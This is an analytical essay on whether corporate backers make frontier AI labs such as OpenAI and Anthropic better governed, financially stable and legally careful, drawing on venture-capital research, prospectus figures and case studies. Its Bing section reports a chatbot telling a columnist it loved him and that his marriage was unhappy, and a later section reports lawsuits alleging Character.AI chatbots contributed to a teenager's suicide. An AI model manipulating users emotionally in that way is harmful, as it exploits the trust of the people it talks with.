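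Corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they often preferred not to have a board seat. A director has a duty to the start-up, which can conflict with the corporation's strategy, and an investor without a seat can pursue that strategy more freely. The former head of Sun's venture arm said that "the interests of a corporation and a venture are seldom, if ever, aligned". Microsoft, Amazon and Google are therefore fairly normal in not sitting on the labs' boards. Corporate investors were avoiding board seats long before concerns about AI monopolies arose, though competition regulators gave these three companies a further reason to do so.

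Corporations don't seem to judge start-ups better when they have already invested in them, either. Benson and Ziedonis (2010), in *Corporate venture capital and the returns to acquiring portfolio companies*, examined start-ups that 61 leading corporate investors bought between 1987 and 2003. The buyer had already funded one in five of them, and those purchases destroyed significant value for the buyers' shareholders, even though the same corporations were otherwise good at acquisitions. Perhaps managers become attached to companies they have backed, or pay extra for technology they already depend on. A partner that has known an AI lab for years therefore may not assess it more accurately.

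Chemmanur and colleagues regard their patent results as evidence against the fear that corporations mainly exploit the start-ups they fund. But start-ups can produce more patents without getting most of the profit from them. *Dumb money or smart money*, the Strategic Management Society's review of many earlier studies, found that start-ups captured significantly less of the value than the corporations did.

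### Venture investors who replace founders

Independent venture funds have a much better record than corporate investors of checking founders' power. Hellmann and Puri (2002), in *Venture capital and the professionalization of start-up firms*, found that companies with venture capital were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, and did so faster. This held whether the founder seemed to resist or both sides agreed. Venture-backed companies were also more likely to adopt personnel policies and stock option plans, and to hire a marketing executive. According to *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup*, the sample was 170 Californian start-ups, and an "outside" chief executive was anyone who was not a founder, including an existing employee.

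This shows that investors have the power to check founders and sometimes use it. It is harder to establish whether they use it well. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that founders may leave because they think the company has poor prospects, or because they only enjoy the early stages. If the company then does badly, the new chief executive may not be to blame. Simply comparing companies that did and didn't replace their founders is therefore weak evidence of whether replacement helps.

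Venture investors can remove founders because they gradually gain control of the board. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced this process with data on when directors joined and left. A typical first board has four members and is controlled by the founders, according to an earlier version of the paper. After the second round of funding, the median board has an independent director who holds the deciding vote between founders and investors. Investors take control in later rounds.

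For AI, the most interesting finding concerns independent directors, who are particularly likely to join a board when the founders and investors have more to disagree about. ECGI's *Board dynamics over startup life cycle* adds that this includes when the investors have a reputation for replacing executives too readily. Later, when the investors are in charge, the independent directors act more as advisers. So even investors with a lot of money at stake often accept a neutral director who can vote against them, at least for a time.

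None of the large corporate partners has gone through these stages at OpenAI or Anthropic. They invested more than almost any venture fund ever has, but did not gain control of either board. The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's non-profit resemble the independent directors of a young start-up, except that no investor majority is due to replace them later. The evidence on venture capital covers investors with board seats and votes, so it is a poor guide to partners that have neither.

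Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that venture investors often use their position to make founders take more risks. A founder usually has most of his wealth in one company, so its failure hurts him far more than it hurts a fund that has invested in many companies.

Suppose a company can either sell itself for $500 million or try a strategy with a 10% chance of making it worth $10 billion and a 90% chance of making it worthless. The risky strategy is worth $1 billion on average, so a fund with many such companies prefers it. A founder who owns 10% must choose between a certain $50 million and a 90% chance of nothing. Many founders would sell. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors persuade founders to take the risk by offering private benefits, such as a chance to sell some shares early or a promise not to replace them when the company struggles.

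If this is right, investors may be giving founders job security in exchange for taking risks, and a founder-friendly investor does not check the founder's power. The argument applies less well to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have backed only a few labs and would lose a major customer if one failed. But because they have other large businesses, they can still bear the loss of a lab more easily than its founders can, so they may well prefer more commercial risk than the founders do.

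### Founders with more votes than shares

Dual-class stock lets founders avoid replacement altogether by giving them more votes per share than other investors. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through such shares.

The usual objection to founder control is that a founder with a small stake bears little of the cost of his own mistakes, an argument Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel make in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*. Suppose a decision would be worth $100 million to him personally, perhaps because it helps another company he owns. If he owns half the shares, he bears half of any loss, so he comes out ahead as long as the decision costs the company less than $200 million. If he owns 5%, he comes out ahead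 as long as it costs less than $2 billion. The incentive worsens at an increasing rate as his stake shrinks, and the other shareholders can't vote him out.

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examines dual-class companies in the United States, separating insiders' claims on profits from their voting power. Companies were worth more when insiders had larger claims on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. These associations may not be causal, because companies that choose dual-class stock differ from others in many ways. A statistical method meant to address this problem produced similar but less certain estimates.

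Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani (2016) give the best defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. A founder may believe in a plan but be unable to prove to anyone else that it will work. If investors can dismiss him, they may do so after a few bad years, even if the plan would have worked. Giving him a large share of the profits doesn't solve this, because he needs to stay in charge long enough to earn them. Investors who dislike the arrangement can pay less for the shares or buy something else.

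This is a reasonable argument for letting a founder run a company his own way for a while. It is a weaker argument for letting him do so forever, since his judgment may get worse and his stake usually shrinks. Some companies therefore end the founder's extra votes after a fixed number of years. The argument also depends on shareholders being able to ask for a discount if they worry about the founder. Members of the public who might be harmed by the company's products get no such discount, because they aren't buying shares.

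At an AI lab, a founder's unusual vision might be to delay a profitable model for another six months of testing. Founder control would protect that decision from impatient investors, though it would equally protect a decision to skip the tests. Research on dual-class stock shows that founder control tends to cost shareholders money, but a cautious founder might also cost them money while benefiting the public.

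### Monitoring for profit and monitoring for safety

The best-supported claim is that a partner helps a lab financially, though the evidence is stronger for growth than for survival. I expect partners to supply money and capacity, expand the lab's sales, and stay while the lab is useful to their own business.

 

None of these studies tested whether partners make a lab more careful about the law, so the evidence gives that idea much less support. The closest result, Hellmann and Puri's on personnel policies and stock options, concerns venture funds and is only weak evidence of whether a company obeys regulators.

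Venture investors restrain founders when they control the board. Corporate partners tend to avoid board seats, and those that took them gained no visible benefit. A partner without votes will therefore probably not restrain the founders unless they threaten its business.

An investor that watches a company closely for financial reasons will notice safety problems that drive customers away. But if a model gives one user in ten million useful help with a biological weapon, the company's accounts may not be affected until someone uses the weapon. To find the problem before then, the investor would have to pay for tests that are unlikely to improve its return.

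Some qualities that make a good investor could make a lab more dangerous. Chemmanur and colleagues treat tolerance of failure as a strength because research needs failed experiments. That tolerance is sensible when the people who lose money have agreed to the risk, but it is a worse quality in an investor when the company's failures could injure people who haven't. The 68% rise in investment among the research-heavy companies Allen and Phillips studied is good for shareholders, but a similar rise at a lab could mean training more powerful models before anyone knows how to test them.

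A board that can replace a founder for losing money can also replace one for ignoring a dangerous test result, if the directors have a reason to care about it. But it could also dismiss a founder for being too cautious, and directors who answer to investors would find that decision much easier to justify from the company's accounts.

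## Do established backers make a lab financially stable?

A lab is financially stable if it can pay its bills and keep training models through a few bad years. Large companies have helped OpenAI and Anthropic survive by funding their early losses. But these companies also sell the labs computing power under contracts that run for up to a decade, so they are now among the labs' largest creditors.

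### What the money paid for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations. By its own account, it received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which was far too little to train large models. Contrary Research notes that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the year OpenAI set up a profit-making arm. Microsoft added more in 2021 and committed about $10 billion in January 2023, for a total of roughly $13 billion. It paid in instalments, and reportedly gave much of the money as credit for its Azure cloud. The credit was nearly as useful as cash because computing power was OpenAI's largest expense, but OpenAI couldn't use it to pay salaries or buy computing power from a cheaper supplier.

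Anthropic's operating losses were largest in 2025. That year it took in about $4.6 billion, spent $7.33 billion on computing power and made an operating loss of $8 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Amazon had invested about $8 billion over three years, roughly what Anthropic lost in 2025 alone.

Amazon and Google invested much more in 2026. Amazon's total reached about $18 billion by October. Mint's *Explained* puts it at $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion. Both accounts add up to $33 billion, so Mint's figure probably leaves out Amazon's latest $5 billion. Google's total rose from about $3 billion to $23 billion. Google paid $10 billion immediately under its April agreement, so it must also have paid about $10 billion of the $30 billion that depended on milestones.

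By then Anthropic's operations were close to breaking even. The Tech Portal reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the notes it had sold to its partners, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. So the partners' recent money has mostly gone towards future capacity.

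Anthropic's established backers haven't supplied all the computing capacity it wants. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and were unwilling to provide everything it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic therefore also rents capacity from SpaceX and smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda, which raises its costs.

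### A backer that collapsed

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, invested about $500 million in Anthropic and held about 8% of it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The collapse did Anthropic little visible harm. Anthropic already had the money, and FTX's administrators sold the shares in two stages in 2024, for about $1.3 billion, to help repay FTX's creditors.

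Anthropic lost an investor that might have contributed to later rounds. But Google invested about $300 million around that time, venture funds followed in 2023, and Amazon made its first commitment in September 2023. An investor's failure is much more dangerous to a company that is still waiting for the investor's money or depends on the investor for something else.

Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google for sales and for collecting payments. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that sales through their clouds made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. The share of revenue was 48% in the first half of 2026, but that figure also includes Microsoft, so Anthropic may have become slightly less dependent on Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, these partners were responsible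 for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Amazon is far less likely to fail than FTX was, but a failure or a serious dispute would interrupt Anthropic's servers, sales and cash at once.

### Labs that could not fund themselves

In 2024 three start-ups that had tried to build leading models gave up much of that work in licence-and-hire deals. In such a deal, a large company pays to license the start-up's technology and hires its leaders and many of its researchers. The start-up continues with its remaining staff and uses the fee to pay its investors. The large company gets most of what it would want from a takeover without buying the start-up. The companies did not publish full terms, so the payments below are press estimates.

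| Lab | Large company and date | Payment | What the lab did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650m | Sold AI services to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330m | Kept a smaller team working on software that automates office tasks |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7bn | Kept its chatbot service, relying more on other companies' models |

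The investors did fairly well. Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in, Adept's roughly recovered their money, and Character.AI's sold at two and a half times the company's last valuation. Staff who moved got secure jobs at rich companies, while the others stayed at start-ups that had lost their leaders. What remained of Character.AI also faced lawsuits over its chatbots.

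All three avoided bankruptcy, but none continued as an independent frontier lab, so it would be strange to call the labs stable. The deals also moved researchers out of whatever governance their start-up had. Researchers who moved from Inflection to Microsoft, for example, left a public benefit corporation for an ordinary company.

Inflection is the clearest test of whether a corporate partner stabilizes a lab, because Microsoft was already one of its main investors. When Inflection's prospects worsened, Microsoft hired the team instead of continuing to fund the lab. Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Adept, and neither kept it going as a developer of large models. Evidently, a corporate investor with a small stake can stop supporting a lab as easily as a venture fund can.

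Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had no partner as large as Microsoft or Amazon. It spent far more on computing power than it earned, and its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. Three months later, a group of investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt. The company survived and still makes its own models, though it is smaller. Its new investors and creditors preserved more of the lab than the large companies did at Inflection or Adept, but image models are much cheaper to train than frontier language models.

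### Money that returns to the investor

Critics describe many AI investments as circular because the lab spends the investor's money on the investor's own products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the company's cloud services. If those services cost $6 billion to provide, the cloud company ends up with only $6 billion less cash. It also reports $10 billion in sales and owns shares it bought for $10 billion.

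This circularity is fine if the lab uses the computing power to earn money from outside customers, but it becomes a problem if the lab can pay its next bill only with another investment. Anthropic earned enough to cover these bills in the first nine months of 2026, when its revenue was $33.2 billion and it spent about $18.8 billion on computing power and infrastructure. The circularity is more worrying for the capacity that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received.

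Anthropic has promised at least $269 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which own shares in it. It will also pay about $161 billion in rent for equipment from Broadcom, which designs chips with Google and joined the private placement alongside Anthropic's listing. These commitments total about $431 billion, or 48% of the $900.9 billion of commitments in Anthropic's November filing.

The partners' contracts are also among the hardest to leave. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes the draft prospectus as saying "we must pay Google the difference" if Anthropic spends less than it promised, and similar terms apply to Amazon. But Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. SpaceX competes with Anthropic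 through xAI, yet its contract protects Anthropic better against a fall in demand than any of the three cloud partners' contracts.

The partners also offer money that Anthropic hasn't yet drawn. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* put this at up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. That matches the sum of Broadcom's $42 billion, Google's remaining $20 billion and Amazon's remaining $15 billion. Google's purchase of $10 billion of shares alongside the listing reduces the total to about $67 billion.

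This reserve is less dependable than cash. Anthropic can draw Amazon's money only as new computing capacity becomes available, which is also when its bills grow. The facility also expires 30 months after the listing, which would be May 2029, according to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Broadcom's notes, which Anthropic can use to cover lease payments, become more expensive when the lab is weak. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate is normally 9%, but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would cost almost $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so each dollar of debt would buy about $1.18 of shares at the other shareholders' expense. These terms would make a bad year worse, though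 the credit would still be useful if Anthropic would otherwise default.

The best argument that the partners would help anyway is that they own so much of the lab. At the listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion. Amazon's stake was worth about as much as everything Anthropic must pay Amazon through 2036. If Anthropic couldn't pay one year's bill, Amazon would probably lose more by forcing it into bankruptcy than by waiting. Banks that finance Anthropic's chips would have less reason to wait because they have no such stake.

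### How long could Anthropic pay?

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. In its 10 November filing, it reported total commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the following twelve months. These figures replaced the $895.4 billion and $69.8 billion it had reported a week earlier. Analysts' October total of about $800 billion covered only the contracts described in the first public filing.

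If Anthropic had no revenue and no costs other than those commitments, its cash would last about 22 months at the first year's rate. More realistically, if investors stopped providing money but customers kept spending at the third-quarter rate, revenue would be about $67.8 billion a year. Anthropic's costs apart from computing power and infrastructure, such as salaries and fees to the cloud companies, were about $30.8 billion a year, which would leave $37 billion a year for its commitments.

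In the first year Anthropic would be about $34 billion short, leaving it with $98 billion in cash. Payments would then rise as more capacity arrived. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. At that level Anthropic would be $66 billion short in the second year and would run out of cash about halfway through the third. If revenue fell by half and its other costs didn't change, the cash would last a little over a year and a half.

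These are rough estimates. The $103 billion leaves out several contracts, including those with Nscale and Lambda, but some of Anthropic's other costs are probably shares for staff, which use no cash. The $103 billion also includes about $37 billion a year for SpaceX. Cancelling that contract would extend the two and a half years to more than four, if Anthropic could keep its customers with less computing power.

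Enough growth would solve the problem. If costs other than computing power stayed at the same share of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $188 billion to cover payments of $103 billion, or 2.8 times its third-quarter rate. Revenue grew by 47% that quarter, and at that pace it would reach the target in less than a year. But growth was already slowing sharply, from about 140% the quarter before.

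International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reports that Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if he bought enough computing power to serve $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save the company. A partner's investment can give Anthropic more time to correct such a mistake, but the size of the mistake depends on how much computing power Anthropic agreed to buy.

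OpenAI has taken a larger risk than Anthropic, measured by commitments relative to revenue. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about 70 times its annualized revenue of about $20 billion. Anthropic's ratio a year later was about 13. OpenAI's revenue has since grown a lot, and both companies' totals mix firm obligations with flexible ones, so the difference in risk is probably smaller than the difference between these ratios.

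### When everyone depends on the same market

A backer is most useful if it stays strong when the lab is weak. FTX's troubles came from cryptocurrency and were unrelated to demand for AI. But a fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic, Amazon's cloud, Google's chip business, Broadcom and Nvidia at the same time. It would also reduce the value of the partners' shares in the labs. Nolan reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and falling valuations could turn such gains into losses.

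Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably bear this, since they earn large profits from shopping, advertising and software. The risk is greater for suppliers that have guaranteed other companies' loans. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to lend $63 billion to a new company, which will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the remaining debt, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if the lenders were owed $60 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

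Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under this agreement and $29 billion under an earlier one. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but has warned that the risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

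Financial authorities have similar concerns. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI companies were becoming more closely tied to one another and to credit markets, so a fall in share prices could also lead to losses on loans. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, could reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The Bank's warning is closer to the complaint about circular deals, while the IMF was mainly concerned with high valuations. Both were worried about the economy rather than the labs, but a lab that needed to raise money during such a fall would find its usual backers short of money or reluctant to spend it.

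### Several backers and a public listing

OpenAI and Anthropic now have enough funders that neither depends on a single partner to survive. OpenAI raised up to $110 billion in February 2026 without Microsoft. Amazon and Google had supplied about $41 billion, or 29%, of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October. Counting the full $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia promised in 2025 would bring the four companies' share to about 40%. Venture funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds have provided much of the rest, though the partners' early support probably helped attract these investors.

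Anthropic's listing further reduced the partners' importance. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its advertised range, and trading began on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market listing, and the private placement brought the total to $107.3 billion. The underwriters' option to buy more shares could raise the public sale to $93.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A small part of the proceeds went to existing shareholders, who had planned to sell 23.6 million shares. If they sold no more than that, Anthropic received about $105 billion before fees.

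In the example where revenue stays flat, that would let Anthropic pay its bills for more than a year and a half longer, or about four years in total. This money also has better terms than the partners' notes, because Anthropic doesn't have to repay it, reach milestones to receive it, or spend it with a particular supplier. The company says raising money through a listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

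But the public shareholders have not promised to invest again. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, while the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. If the price fell far, Anthropic would have to sell many more shares to raise the same amount, and it might not find enough buyers. Craig Coben, a former Bank of America executive, called the offering "too crucial to fail" because investors needed it to justify the value of other AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic targets valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for blockbuster IPO*. Investors therefore had a reason to support the sale in November, but they have no obligation to pay for computing power in 2029.

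For the next few years, Anthropic's own cash and revenue will probably do more to keep it stable than any one partner. The partners would become important again in a long slump, when Anthropic might need to draw on their notes or ask for more time to pay. They would have much more bargaining power than they have now, and could demand cheaper shares, larger purchase commitments or voting rights in return.

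## Do they make a lab more careful about law and compliance?

A lab with plenty of cash can still break the law or sell a product that injures people. The argument for corporate partners is that they have more to lose from this than the lab does, so they insist on better conduct. They have four main ways to do so.

Before a partner invests, its lawyers can carry out due diligence by asking the lab for its contracts, details of its legal disputes, and proof that it has the rights to the material it uses. If they find a problem, the partner can decline to invest, pay less, or make the lab promise to fix it. A partner that resells a lab's models can also test each one and set conditions before offering it to customers. If the partner promises to pay its customers' copyright claims, it has a reason to stop the model from copying other people's work. People who sue the lab may also sue the partner,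 so the partner has a reason to find out what the lab is doing.

A partner usually does due diligence only when it invests, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. The conditions a partner sets for reselling a lab's models can apply to every new model, so they should be the most useful of the four.

### Microsoft's conditions for selling Grok

Microsoft sells many companies' models through its Azure cloud. In May 2025 it added Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's xAI, with a free two-week preview (Microsoft, *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, 2025). Warren (2025) reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that Satya Nadella had pushed for the deal and that Grok 3 arrived just in time for Microsoft's developer conference.

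Microsoft was slower to offer Grok 4 to customers. xAI released it on 9 July, days after Grok posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI did not publish a system card, the safety report that labs usually release with a new frontier model. Microsoft's staff spent July red teaming Grok 4, deliberately attacking it to find its faults. One source called some early results "very ugly", according to Dataconomy (2025), and Microsoft prepared a private preview instead of offering the model to all its customers.

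Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale around the end of September. In its launch post, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI on safety for a month and that its content filter would be on by default. It gave customers more detail in *Grok 4* (2025), and did the same for later versions in *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026) and *grok-4.3*.

| Model | What Microsoft found | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
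| Grok 4 | "Less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower safety and jailbreak scores | Turned its filter on by default; advised customers to add safety instructions and run their own tests |
| Grok 4.1 | The same | Added a safety instruction that customers cannot switch off |
| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe" than the others, with higher risks of hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and of jailbreaks | Required customers to use both the filter and safety instructions |

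This is the best evidence that a large company can make AI safer by selling it. Microsoft tested the models, published unflattering results about products it was selling, and gradually tightened its conditions. Customers who bought Grok through Azure got safeguards that xAI had not provided.

There is much less evidence that Microsoft changed xAI itself. Microsoft refers customers to an xAI report on Grok 4, so xAI had published one by the time of the general sale, but critics had been demanding it since July and may have been the reason. Microsoft reached much the same verdict on Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.3, so xAI did not catch up with its competitors on Microsoft's tests. Microsoft kept selling the models anyway. It conceded that the safeguards it required for Grok 4.3 "will probably not mitigate all the risks", and customers who disliked those safeguards could buy from xAI directly.

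Microsoft's testing may not have kept up with the releases either. The safety finding on its page for Grok 4.2 is about Grok 4.1. Its page for the preview of Grok 4.6, *grok-4.6*, lists uses to avoid but does not compare the model's safety with that of other models. The comparison may be missing because Grok had improved or because Microsoft had not finished its tests.

The wait for Grok 4 is weaker evidence of caution than the test results, because Grok 3 also reached Azure about three months after its launch in February 2025. Microsoft had no reported stake in xAI, which made it a reseller rather than a corporate partner. It could therefore criticise Grok without lowering the value of an investment of its own.

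### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's models on Azure as soon as OpenAI releases them, according to Dataconomy. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI for these models. The companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. They set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

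This is close to what supporters of corporate partners would want, because people from outside the lab review a model before its public release. But the best-known accusation of breaking the procedure is against Microsoft.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said he had been told that it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. His account appeared in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished in June 2024. In the same article, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

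Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, so the denial left the matter open. But an April 2026 New Yorker investigation also concluded that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

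On that account, Microsoft caused the problem even though OpenAI, the lab it was supposed to make more careful, had urged it to take more care. OpenAI also handled the episode badly if Kokotajlo is right that the board took no action once it knew.

### The release of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft took a larger risk in February 2023, when it released a Bing chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) reported that Roose was "deeply unsettled". Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

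Microsoft had two warnings about its Bing chatbot. Users in India and Indonesia had used a similar chatbot the previous November, and The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* concluded that the company knew of the chatbot's flaws before the launch. OpenAI had also told Microsoft to move slowly because the chatbot might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Warren covered in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*.

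Microsoft said it had to learn from real users. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). This defence has some merit, since Microsoft began with a limited group of users, the chatbot mostly embarrassed the company, and Microsoft imposed the five-turn limit within days.

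But the launch is strong evidence against the idea that a big brand makes a company cautious. Microsoft had far more to lose from a scandal than OpenAI did, but it evidently thought the chance to take customers from Google's search engine was worth the risk.

Shaw told the Times that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology. If so, Microsoft followed the procedure in February and still released a product with known faults. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said at the Musk v. OpenAI trial in 2026 that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

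### Copyright promises and pirated books

In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers, and pay any damages, if copyright owners sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants. The promise covers only customers who use Microsoft's built-in filters. Later that year Microsoft extended it, on similar conditions, to customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure.

This arrangement is sensible because a customer can't easily tell whether a paragraph or a piece of code copies someone else's work, while Microsoft can build a filter that catches many copies. Microsoft also has a reason to build a good filter, since it pays if the filter fails. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within a few months, so competition for business customers probably did as much as any partner's influence to spread the practice.

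Microsoft's promise is about what a model produces, though, and hardly addresses how the lab obtained its training material. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books by the summer of 2022. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

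Amazon and Google did not cause this problem, because they invested after the downloads had ended. Google first invested only months later, and Amazon did so in September 2023. Either their due diligence missed the pirated books or it found them and the companies invested anyway, and they have not said which. When Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in November 2024, it certainly knew that authors had accused Anthropic of piracy, because the authors had sued in August.

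Investing anyway made financial sense. A shareholder with Amazon's post-listing stake in Anthropic, 14.7%, bears about $220 million of a $1.5 billion payment. Amazon recorded gains of more than 70 times that on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. An investor that expected gains that large would have little reason to walk away over a claim the lab could settle.

Anthropic did become more careful before the authors sued. In early 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed books. Alsup ruled that this was lawful. Amazon and Google had already invested, so they may have encouraged the change. But Anthropic's own legal worries, which Alsup's ruling describes, would be enough to explain it.

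### When someone sues the partner as well

The New York Times sued both OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Microsoft was a defendant partly because it had built the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and partly because it sold products that used those models. Its legal exposure came from taking part in the work rather than from owning shares in OpenAI.

Microsoft had promised three months earlier to cover its customers' copyright claims, so it clearly expected lawsuits of some kind. It partly addressed the risk by adding filters to the product, and it was ready to set money aside to pay for claims. But it kept selling OpenAI's models while the courts decided whether the training was legal.

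The lawsuits over Character.AI are about personal injury. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, but Google declined to release it, reportedly over safety concerns. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Google sold cloud services to the start-up and rehired both founders through its licence-and-hire deal of August 2024.

Two months later, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, both its founders and Google. She said Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to his death. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the product. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case against Google go forward, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI moved to settle her suit and those of several other families.

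Google's caution kept it from releasing the product in 2021, but the people who disagreed with that decision built a similar product elsewhere. The boy died about five months before the licensing deal, so the deal could not have caused his death. Google may have missed the danger as a supplier, though cloud companies rarely check how a customer's chatbot talks to teenagers.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Neither company has said that Google asked for the change. The suits may make large companies more careful in future licence-and-hire deals, because they suggest that licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff, without buying the company, does not guarantee protection from its legal problems.

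### Do established companies have better safeguards of their own?

Large listed companies generally have internal audit, a practice they can pass on to a lab they partner with. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes its place in a common system with three lines of responsibility. The staff who make a product manage its risks, specialists such as compliance officers advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board of directors rather than the chief executive, so managers can't easily suppress bad news.

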